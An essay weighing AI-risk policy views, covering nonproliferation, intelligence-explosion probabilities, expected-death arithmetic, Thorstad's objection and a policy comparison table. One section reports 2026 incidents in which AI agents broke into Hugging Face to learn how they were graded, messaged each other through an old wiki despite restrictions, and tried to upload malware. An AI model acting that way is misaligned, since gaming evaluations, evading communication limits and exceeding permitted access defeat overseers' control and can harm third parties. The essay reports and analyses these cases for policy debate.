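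Unlike resilience, nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restrictions delay access by a few months at most, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. It also accepts that misuse can spread faster than ordinary adoption, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. That makes a delay of a few months more valuable than the paper suggests, because defenders could use the time to repair their systems.

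### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The break-in at Hugging Face tested this view. OpenAI's agents attacked the company to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. In other incidents, OpenAI agents exchanged messages through an old wiki despite restrictions, and tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

In September, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in one field, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

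Narayanan and Kapoor still think their framework explains the events. Known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and the agents became notorious when they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest urgently in better control, because known methods will not be enough for more capable agents.

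The incidents show that AI systems can do unauthorised harm without being superintelligent, but they are much weaker evidence that such systems could destroy humanity. It is also too early to conclude that dangerous agents will always reveal themselves, because people know only about the cases that someone detected and disclosed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two incidents, in May and June, that became public only after the July attack on Hugging Face.

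### Does the explosion question matter?

Noah Smith thinks people spend too much time on the intelligence explosion. He wrote on Noahpinion in November that AI went in three years from failing at simple sums to solving a problem no mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at the same steady pace, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he says the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

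He also argues that people can do little about an explosion if one is possible. Halving the speed of progress would delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe governments and companies could achieve one.

Noah Smith is right that dangerous machines do not have to arrive suddenly, although steady progress on benchmarks does not guarantee superhuman ability at everything else. He thinks slower development might let safety research catch up if progress is steady, but that an explosion would immediately leave this research behind, so the value of slowing down depends on which kind of progress people expect.

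Others favour slowing down. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Mowshowitz considers such a rapid loss of control a realistic possibility but unlikely in 2027.

### From 20 per cent to 1 per cent

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the probability of an explosion. Suppose that an explosion would bring a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that AI would bring a 1 per cent chance of doing so without one. If p is the probability of an explosion, then

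expected deaths = 8 billion × (0.1p + 0.01(1 − p)).

| Probability of an explosion | Expected deaths with an explosion | Expected deaths without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 million | 64 million | 224 million |
| 5% | 40 million | 76 million | 116 million |
| 1% | 8 million | 79 million | 87 million |

When the probability of an intelligence explosion falls from 20 to 1 per cent, the danger from an explosion falls by 95 per cent, but the total danger falls by only about 60 per cent.

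The best precaution also depends on the probability of an explosion. Suppose one policy removes a tenth of the danger from an explosion, and another at the same cost removes a tenth of the danger that exists without one. If the probability is 20 per cent, the first saves 16 million expected lives and the second 6.4 million. If it is 1 per cent, the first saves 0.8 million and the second 7.9 million. The two policies are equally good when the probability is about 9 per cent.

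Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the figures above. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds, but nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. The figures are invented, so they cannot justify a particular budget, but they do show that a sceptic about the explosion also needs an argument about the 1 per cent.

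### Small probabilities of vast harm

The result is very different if the loss includes everyone who might have lived in the future. With 10¹⁶ future people, the policy aimed at an explosion saves an expected 20 trillion lives when p is 20 per cent and a trillion when p is 1 per cent. Even if p were one in a million, the policy would save an expected 100 million. Almost no amount of doubt would then make the precaution a bad idea. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises such an enormous reward for your wallet that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over.

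Thorstad objects at two points. One is the probability, since he demands strong evidence for extraordinary claims. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he also challenges the vast number on the other side of the multiplication. If humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, the expected number of centuries still to come is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, raises that figure to 0.82/0.2, or 4.1. The gain is a tenth of a century, and it would be the same whatever the risk per century. Surviving this century is therefore worth much less than it seems if later centuries are just as dangerous.

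The gain could still be enormous if the risk fell sharply after this century and stayed low. Some people expect a friendly superintelligence to cause that drop, but someone who doubts the intelligence explosion has less reason to expect this soon. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good answer to calculations that assume a vast future without defending that assumption. It doesn't affect the table of expected deaths, which counts only people alive now.

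### Which policies depend on who is right?

Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups and expect three to help whatever happens. The fourth, which includes releasing powerful models openly, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The table compares some of the main proposals.

| Policy | If progress stays gradual | If an explosion is likely |
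|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals which harms are occurring | May give early warning |
| Better cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Limits misuse | Removes some means of attack |
| Research on controlling AI agents | Prevents accidents in testing and use | Helps at first, but may fail against a superintelligence |
| Open release of powerful models | Spreads power and helps defenders | Puts dangerous systems beyond recall |
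| Licences that limit who can build powerful AI | Concentrates power in a few companies | Leaves fewer projects to monitor |

Both camps can support the first three policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their comparison of AI with past technologies but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because defences must keep up with attackers. The case for the last two policies depends on which camp is right, since each policy could worsen the danger that most concerns the other camp.

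A pause is harder to classify, because its critics include people who fear an intelligence explosion. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest preparing for a pause without yet imposing one. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking governments to develop tools to slow automated AI research. Fist and Khan think little would be lost by doing some of this work if the danger turned out to be small. LawAI also favours keeping options open, because what transformative AI could do is deeply uncertain.

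Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments tend to expand such powers. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software, a technology that later made online banking possible. They want anyone who proposes emergency restrictions on AI to say in advance where these would stop. A law with a stated trigger and an expiry date would meet part of that objection, because legislators could debate the limits before an emergency and would have to vote again to keep the restrictions.
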